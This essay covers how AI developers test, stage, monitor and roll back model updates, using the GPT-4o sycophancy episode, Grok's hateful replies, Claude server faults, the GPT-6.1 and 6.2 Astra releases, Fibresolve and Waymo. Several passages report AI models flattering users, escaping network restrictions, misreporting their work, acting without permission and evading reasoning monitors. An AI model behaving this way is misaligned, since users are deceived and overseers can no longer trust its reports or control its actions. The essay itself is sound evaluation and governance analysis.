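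Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests, safety tests and a small A/B test, and its own experts spent time using the model. The safety tests that could block a release were mostly about malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide. The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance but hadn't yet made that work part of the process. It chose to rely on the favourable numbers despite the experts' unease, and released the update.

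OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the earlier version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. ChatGPT then had 500 million users a week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first notice about the fault.

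OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These measure approval, and people often approve of flattery. Testing with ten times as many users would have measured more precisely how much people liked the model, but it would not have measured harm. OpenAI had also trained the model partly to earn good ratings, so good ratings in the trial were poor evidence that the training had gone well.

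Even a small trial could have been enough with a suitable measure. If the share of sycophantic replies rose from 10% to 20%, grading about 200 conversations from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, argues that the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers' judgment. This is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, and if any vague doubt could stop a release, many good updates would never reach users. OpenAI could instead have asked the testers for examples of what felt wrong, then graded a few hundred replies from each version for those faults.

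OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when it has only rough measurements or testers' judgments. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes run an early trial for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Volunteers can describe what feels wrong, but they aren't a random sample, so their reports are more useful for deciding what to measure than for estimating how common a fault is. OpenAI appears to have kept at least part of its promise, since it published scores for emotional reliance when it updated ChatGPT that October.

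### How long a harm takes to show

Suppose an update doubles a serious harm from 1 to 2 per 10,000 conversations, in a service with a million conversations a day. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, the developer needs this many conversations per version:

7.85 × (0.0001 + 0.0002) / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

The candidate reaches that number in about 24 days with 1% of the traffic, or 2.4 days with 10%. Either way, it has by then caused about 47 failures, 24 more than the current version would have, so a smaller share only spreads the same harm over a longer period.

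A smaller share does reduce the harm done after detection, while people check the alarm, decide what to do and switch the system back. The last column assumes this delay lasts three days.

| Share of traffic | Time to detection | Extra failures before detection | Extra failures during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24 days | 24 | 3 |
| 10% | 2.4 days | 24 | 30 |
| 50% | 11 hours | 24 | 150 |

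The response can be slow even when the alarm is fast. In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, but that OpenAI took about two and a half more hours to stop the run.

Releasing a good update slowly also prolongs avoidable harm. If the update halves the harm from 2 to 1 per 10,000, people left on the current version suffer about 2,300 avoidable failures during a 24-day trial at 1%, compared with about 210 during a 2.4-day trial at 10%. If the update were bad, the 1% trial would prevent only 27 failures compared with the 10% trial. On these figures, the longer trial makes sense only if a harmful update is at least about 80 times as likely as a beneficial one.

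A short stage at 1% is still worthwhile because it catches large faults while they affect few conversations. If an update makes one conversation in a hundred fail, the 1% share will produce about four failures in the first hour, instead of the one a day the developer would expect. A full release would produce more than 400 in that hour. After a day or so without such a fault, the developer has little reason to stay at 1%, unless the harm takes time to develop.

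These times also assume that the developer recognises every failure. An AI grader that wrongly flags 0.8% of conversations, like the one tested on the mental-health chatbot Ash, would raise the requirement from 235,000 conversations per version to about 13 million. People can avoid this increase by reviewing everything the grader flags, about 1,900 conversations per version.

### Checking every day without false alarms

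Someone watching a live release will want to check the results at least daily. Confidence sequences allow this without extra false alarms. For rare failures, a developer could run a simpler method by hand.

The developer gives the candidate and a comparison group equal shares of traffic. If the two versions are equally harmful, each new failure is equally likely to come from either. If the candidate is twice as harmful, two-thirds of the failures will come from it. The developer starts a score at 1 and updates it after every failure:

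- If the failure came from the candidate, multiply the score by 4/3, which is 2/3 divided by 1/2.
- If it came from the current version, multiply the score by 2/3, which is 1/3 divided by 1/2.
- If the score reaches 20, stop the release.

When the versions are equally harmful, the two multipliers average 1, so the score stays the same on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long and however often the developer checks it. Eleven failures in a row from the candidate would be enough to stop the release. If the harm has doubled, the score takes about 55 failures on average to reach 20, or roughly 185,000 conversations per version. This is sooner than with the fixed test, though about one time in ten the score takes more than twice that long.

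A developer that watches twenty harms this way needs a threshold of 400 for each to keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5%, which roughly doubles the average wait. It should also assign versions by user, so that nobody switches between them mid-conversation. Since one user may then have several related failures, it should count only the first from each.

The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that an update is safe. After one day at a 1% share, the current version would cause about one failure and a candidate that doubles the harm would cause about two, which is far too few to tell them apart. A developer that expands the release just because no alarm has sounded is following the no-detected-harm rule, which lets it expand faster by collecting less evidence.

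A staged release needs a separate condition for expanding, such as a non-inferiority test, which checks that the update is not worse than the current version by more than a set tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is one extra failure per 10,000 conversations and the update does not change the failure rate. The update then has an 80% chance of passing with about 124,000 conversations per version. Collecting them takes 12 days if the update receives 1% of traffic, and just over one day if it receives 10%.

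### Harms that develop over weeks and users who adapt

The 1% and 10% trials in the example include the same number of conversations, but nobody in the 10% trial uses the candidate for more than 2.4 days. If people gradually come to depend on a chatbot and the harm starts only in the third week, the 10% trial will end before the harm appears.

In its first notice about GPT-4o, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure, but it is still a measure of approval, and a person who has become dependent on a chatbot may be very satisfied with it.

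To detect slow harms, a developer can leave a random *holdback* group on the old version after everyone else has moved to the new one. Suppose the same doubling of harm begins some weeks after release. With a 1% holdback, the developer would need about 13 days to detect it, and the other users would meanwhile suffer about 1,300 extra failures. A 5% holdback would cut both figures to about a fifth. If the update is good, people in the holdback group miss its benefits until the comparison ends.

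An update can also change how people use the system. A warmer chatbot may draw them into more conversations about their private lives. If harmful replies per conversation fall by 10% but people hold 30% more conversations, each user receives 17% more harmful replies. A developer that counts only harm per conversation would think the update had helped, so it should also count harm per user. A more cautious chatbot may instead drive people with risky questions to another product. The measured harm would then fall, but those people may be no safer.

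Attackers adapt too, and when one finds a way around a safeguard, thousands of others may copy it the next day. A low failure rate in the first month can't rule this out, so a developer has to keep monitoring after the release is complete.

### Grok in July 2025 and Claude in August 2025

An A/B test assumes that giving the candidate to one person doesn't affect another person's results. This assumption is doubtful for Grok, which replies to posts on X where everyone can read them. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, a code change restored discarded instructions for Grok to be unafraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to be engaging. xAI, the company behind Grok, found through experiments that these lines led Grok to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. One user's hateful exchange could therefore influence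 the replies that others received.

xAI noticed the replies the next morning, within the 16 hours that the change was live. The statement that Engadget quotes describes no test or limited trial before release. Detection was fast partly because the replies were public. xAI's own post on 8 July credited X's millions of users with helping it find problems quickly, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports. Nobody else sees a private conversation in which a chatbot encourages someone's delusion.

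The cause is less clear than xAI's explanation suggests. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) notes that xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The two changes came within days of each other, so outsiders can't tell from their timing how much each contributed. If xAI had released each change to a random share of users, it could have measured their effects separately, except where users in one group influenced those in the other.

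Anthropic took much longer to detect three server faults that made Claude's replies worse in August and September 2025. The dates below come from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

| Fault | Introduced | Fixed or rolled back |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers meant for very long inputs | 5 August | From 4 September |
| Stray foreign characters and obvious errors in code | 25 August | 2 September |
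| A bug that sometimes discarded the most probable next word | 25–26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

Anthropic ordinarily runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers try out changes, and releases them first to small "canary" groups. These checks didn't reveal the faults. The company says its evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't reported. Because each fault caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, the complaints seemed random.

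The first fault initially affected only 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic shared traffic among its servers inadvertently raised that proportion. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests. Complaints had risen sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to the traffic change. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

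An average over all requests can hide such a fault. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of replies from the wrong servers are bad, compared with 10% from the right ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall rate rises only from 10% to 10.08%. Detecting this would take about 2.2 million replies from before the change and as many from after it, while comparing the two kinds of server directly would take about 200 replies from each. A developer that records which server, filter and instructions produced each reply can make the direct comparison as soon as someone suspects a problem.

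The third fault appeared when engineers removed an old workaround. They believed they had fixed the underlying bug, but the workaround had been hiding a deeper one. All three faults harmed quality rather than safety, but a safety filter missing from a few servers would be just as hard to detect from averages.

Anthropic promised to develop more sensitive evaluations and to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. But the following spring, it resolved separate faults in Claude Code only after weeks of complaints.

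### Deciding to roll back

A developer can act before the evidence is overwhelming. The score from the stopping rule is how many times more likely the observed failures are if the harm has doubled than if it hasn't changed. Suppose the developer thought before release that there was a 10% chance of a doubling. A score of 5 raises that to about 36%, and a score of 20 to about 69%. The developer could stop expanding the release at 5 and roll back at 20. Pausing at 5 will hold up as many as one in five harmless updates, but a short pause is much less disruptive than a rollback.

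For a severe harm, 20 may be too high, because a 36% chance that a chatbot is causing twice as many deaths would justify rolling back at once. If the update also reduces some other harm, rolling it back will restore that harm, so the developer has to weigh the two harms using the severity weights it chose before testing.

To roll back quickly, the developer needs to keep the old version ready to run, with enough servers and with filters trained to work with it. It also has to name someone who can order a rollback at any time, and someone to inform the regulator if the law requires a report. Changing the model's instructions is usually faster than restoring the old version, as it was for GPT-4o. But the new instructions are also an update, probably released with less testing than the one they are meant to fix, so they should be temporary.

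Some effects remain after a rollback. If the candidate saved notes about users for later conversations, the old version may go on using them. People may also have changed their work to suit the new version or become attached to it, so going back gets harder the longer it has been in use. And an AI agent may have deleted files that nobody can recover.

### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before any public release. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that it also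 did worse on two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report didn't name. According to Mint, the model continued with projects without asking permission and relied on external tools when this was unsafe.

A trial with 1% of users would have been a poor way to settle these doubts. An agent that exceeds its authority can do permanent damage in a single session, however few people have access to it. A model that misreports its actions makes live monitoring less reliable, because users can't complain about something they don't know it did. But by holding the model back, OpenAI gave up the chance to learn how often these faults would have occurred in ordinary use, which would have helped show whether its standard was too strict.

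OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. According to OpenAI's safety summary, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This kind of failure to report honestly had been part of the case against GPT-6.1. The press reports give no scores for GPT-6.1, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had reduced the fault or accepted more of it.

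OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A fall in monitoring alarms after release would therefore be even harder to interpret than it was for GPT-6 Astra.

Outside testers found another fault before the release. The biosecurity group SecureBio received early access on 26 October, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the filters around the model turned off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated variants a week later. OpenAI's repaired variant refused every request in the same test, and variants with the full production safeguards had refused them throughout. A week can therefore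 be enough to fix a known fault. But OpenAI made this repair in response to the test, so checking whether it works more widely would require new requests.

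## What regulators and safety frameworks require for an update

A developer that sets its own tolerances can choose loose ones, and outsiders rarely see the evidence behind a release. Laws and published safety frameworks limit that freedom to varying degrees. They differ on which updates need new evidence, how much evidence is enough, whether that evidence must cover every affected group, and what the developer must monitor after release.

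### Which updates need new evidence

The most detailed rules cover medical devices. In the United States, a maker generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before any change that alters what a device is for or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The maker can avoid reapplying by using a *predetermined change control plan*, which the FDA reviews along with the device. The plan lists the changes the maker may make later, describes how the maker will test each one and what counts as passing, and assesses the risks. The maker can then release any listed change that passes without applying again.

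FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives hypothetical examples of the limits of such a plan. The edition that replaced it in August 2025 keeps the same three parts. In one example, a company has a plan to retrain the software behind a hospital alarm, and the retrained model can predict a patient's crisis before it begins, which the old one couldn't do. The company must submit a new application before claiming this ability, because the plan didn't say how to test it. In another, a company makes a change that its plan lists, but must also apply again because it has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one it promised. If a company ignores its plan, the FDA can seize the device or seek an injunction.

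The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as those used in medicine or hiring. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the provider described in the first assessment are exempt, but the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval.

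The Act sets separate duties for developers of the general-purpose models behind chatbots, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the accompanying Code of Practice as voluntary guidance on how to meet these duties. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to revise their report on a model when a change, such as further training or access to new tools, materially undermines the earlier case that the model is safe.

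California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the National Law Review. Their developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, but the law doesn't define "substantially modified". New York's RAISE Act, in effect from 1 January 2027, also regulates the largest developers, and Illinois' SB 315 adds audits from 2028. An auditor could help because otherwise the developer alone decides whether an update was substantial. A change to the instructions given to a model, like the one behind Grok's hateful posts in July 2025, may not count as modifying the model.

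SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must cover, among other things, how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model. Each company chooses what triggers a new evaluation. Under its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to re-evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning. Anthropic's October 2024 policy used a fourfold increase or six months of fine-tuning. Both companies have since rewritten these policies. OpenAI's April 2025 framework relied more on judgement. It covered small updates that brought unexpectedly large gains in ability, and deployment changes that made an earlier safety report inapplicable.

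An outsider can easily check a threshold measured in computing power or months, but many harmful updates would never reach it. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users didn't need a large increase in computing power. OpenAI's wording fits updates better, but its framework covered catastrophic abilities, so flattery wouldn't have triggered it either.

UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU and Japan apply, requires a carmaker to have an approved process for managing software updates and to check whether each update affects anything the authorities approved. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles and can change the software without prior approval, and regulators mostly act afterwards, through recalls.

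### What counts as enough evidence

Fibresolve is a program that reads chest scans and indicates whether a patient has idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024 together with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which Fibresolve's maker, IMVARIA, developed under that plan. It adds a second image model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the program uses the first version instead.

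The comparison worked as follows:

1. Train the new version on patients who don't appear in the test.
2. Run both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. These patients had also served to validate the first version.
3. Check that the new version meets the original targets of more than 30% sensitivity (the share of ill patients it identifies) and more than 80% specificity (the share of other patients it correctly clears).
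4. Check that neither measure is more than 10 percentage points worse than before, using a non-inferiority test.

| Measure | First version | Second version | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The update passed easily. The two versions disagreed on only ten patients, and the totals imply that the new version was correct on eight of them. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would happen about 11% of the time. The paper's p-value of 1.00 comes from comparing how often each version indicated the disease, which was 63 times for both. The results show that the update is not much worse than the old version and weakly suggest that it is slightly better.

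The tolerance is harder to defend. If sensitivity fell by 10 points, the program would miss nearly a quarter of the patients it now identifies. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say the plan set this tolerance in advance, based on the lower end (31%) of the first version's confidence interval. By that method, a smaller first study would have justified a larger tolerance, because its interval would have been wider. It would be better to base the tolerance on how many missed diagnoses doctors could accept.

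Reusing the same patients is reasonable for one planned change, if the developers can't see the individual results. It becomes riskier with each further update, as developers learn which changes score well on those 300 people. The FDA asks makers how they will prevent this. It also asks them to compare each new version with both the original and the latest one, which guards against slow decline over many updates. A maker has to record a failed test and hold back the change. It may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan, such as a faulty data file, but it makes that judgement itself.

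The EU's Code of Practice normally requires outside experts to evaluate a general-purpose model. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a developer can skip this by showing that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, based partly on comparable benchmark performance. *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu says that developers of similarly safe or safer models can also be exempt from publishing summaries of their safety reports.

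This exemption saves a lot of work when an update changes almost nothing. But if "comparable" only means that the developer found no significant difference, an update could qualify just because testing failed to detect a harm. A non-inferiority test with a published tolerance would fix this. Benchmarks can also miss the relevant change, as OpenAI's hard prompts did for some of GPT-5.4's faults.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish its assessment but sets no pass mark, so the law doesn't prevent the developer from releasing a version that did worse than the last one. The pressure not to release such a version comes from readers of the report, who need to know the sample size and tolerance to judge it.

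### Whether the evidence has to cover every group

In its guidance, the FDA asks for test data that represent the people a device is for, by race, ethnicity, sex, age and severity of disease. It also asks makers which high-risk subgroups they will examine. A company that wants to use a device on patients outside the intended population has to apply again. But the guidance is only a recommendation, and it doesn't call for a device to pass a separate test for every subgroup.

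Of the 300 patients in the Fibresolve test, 85.7% were White and 43 were not. If the disease was as common among those 43 as in the whole group, about 12 had it, so a single patient would change the measured sensitivity by 8 points. A group that small can't rule out a decline of 10 points or more. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that the plan called for comparing subgroup performance with the earlier version's to confirm non-inferiority, but they describe their subgroup results as exploratory and say these can't support claims about particular groups. The result for patients whose lungs still worked well is clear enough to matter anyway. Both versions identified only 11.8% of cases among them, so the update didn't improve detection of early disease.

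Less public information is available about other devices. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the public summaries of all 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, of which 28 had change control plans. Only 43.5% of the summaries reported the sex of the people in the data, and 15.5% reported race or ethnicity. The change control plans may include more detail, but a hospital that serves mostly Black patients usually can't tell from a summary whether anyone tested the device, let alone a later update, on Black patients.

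The laws on general-purpose models mostly don't address whether an update makes a system safer. SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An update that makes a chatbot much worse at talking to teenagers about dieting could injure far more than 50 people without meeting that definition, because the injuries would happen across many separate conversations.

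### What developers have to watch afterwards

The FDA expects makers to keep tracking injuries and performance after each update. In its guidance, it asks how they will notice if performance declines for one group of patients, and whether they have criteria for returning to the previous version. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, points out that the FDA's adverse event database can't capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because that isn't a reportable event.

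AI laws rely on incident reports too. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Assembly staff noted that legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm, which excludes near misses. New York allows 72 hours. The EU's Code requires developers to report incidents affecting critical infrastructure within two days and to keep safety records for at least ten years.

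Such reports are a good way to learn about a sudden disaster, but not that an update has raised the rate of harmful replies from 2% to 3%, because each bad reply looks like one the old version might have written. To detect that increase, a regulator would need rates measured the same way before and after the update, which these rules mostly don't require.

### The Waymo school-bus update

In late 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo released an update to keep its cars from driving past school buses with flashing red lights. American drivers must stop for these lights because children may be crossing. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo said its cars might slow down or stop at first and then drive on.

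| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the earliest software covered by the later recall |
| 22 September | A Waymo car fails to remain stopped for a bus in Atlanta |
| 17 October | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opens an investigation |
| 5 November | Waymo assures the Austin school district that certain updates are in place |
| 17 November | Waymo finishes updating all 3,067 affected cars |
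| 20 November | The district asks Waymo to stop driving during school-bus hours |
| 10 December | Waymo notifies NHTSA of a recall |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Austin buses record more incidents |
| 23 January | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opens its own investigation |

The recall covered the update Waymo had finished installing in November, not a second repair, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). By the time Waymo filed the recall, the district had already recorded failures after the update. The Washington Times (2025) reported at least three since 17 November.

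The district's November letter listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's assurance, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) puts the total at 24 by mid-January, though Education Week (2026) gives 23. Using the count of 24, the cars committed 14 violations in roughly the first eleven weeks of school and ten in the next ten weeks, about three of which were holidays. If the update had halved the weekly rate, four or five violations would have been more typical in the second period. The counts show no sign of a large improvement, but they are small, some cars didn't get the update until 17 November, and the comparison assumes that the cars met buses equally often in both periods.

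Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any of them happened before 20 August, the software Waymo recalled can't have been the only cause.

Waymo said in December that the update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses, and it refused to suspend service during school-bus hours. It also said it had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Both claims could be true, but neither shows that Waymo had fixed the fault. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, so a car could do better than they do and still have the fault. The crash figure is an average over all of Waymo's driving, in which children getting off a bus are a tiny subgroup.

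NHTSA demanded answers and documents from Waymo, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The NTSB, which can recommend changes but can't order them, began looking for the probable cause of the January incidents, one of which involved a bus on a special-needs route. No regulator had to approve the update before Waymo installed it, and the recall didn't force the cars off the road while the district was still recording violations.

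The public knows about these failures mainly because the buses carry cameras. An outside observer had counted violations before the update and could keep counting them the same way afterwards. Most chatbot users have no outside observer keeping a similar count.

### Approving changes before anyone knows the problem

Supporters of advance approval mainly argue that it gets updates to patients sooner. The IMDRF (2025), a forum of medical-device regulators from several countries, warned in a draft that ordinary review can delay important updates for patients. Its final document, published on 6 August, covers only software, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. SAGES, an American surgeons' society, argues in *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* that without plans approved in advance, reviews would become a bottleneck for systems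 that keep improving. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, who have a stake in the question, say that under the older rules an improvement like theirs could have taken years to reach patients.

The main objection to these plans is that people write them before they know what will go wrong. The FDA partly agrees. Its guidance says that most changes to the conditions or patients a device is for would be difficult to assess in advance, and recommends limiting plans to a few specific changes. Some industry lawyers think the agency is too cautious. FDA Law Blog's *Indeterminate Change* (2024) criticizes a draft for medical devices in general for excluding a change involving heart-rhythm alarms that seemed unlikely to add any new risk.

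The Waymo case shows how a plan could fail. If a regulator had approved a plan in early 2025 for improving how the cars respond to stopped buses, and the test required only that the car stop, software that made cars stop and then drive on would have passed. A plan is much safer for a change like Fibresolve's, where the maker adds new information to a familiar task and the correct diagnosis is known for every test patient.

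For unexpected faults, a regulator could instead approve the company's response in advance. It could decide who supplies the test cases, who counts failures after the repair, and how many failures force the company to suspend or limit the service. Under such a plan, Waymo could still have installed its update in November without waiting for permission. But if the limit had been two more violations, the company would have had to stop driving during Austin's school-bus hours by 20 November, when the district had already counted five.
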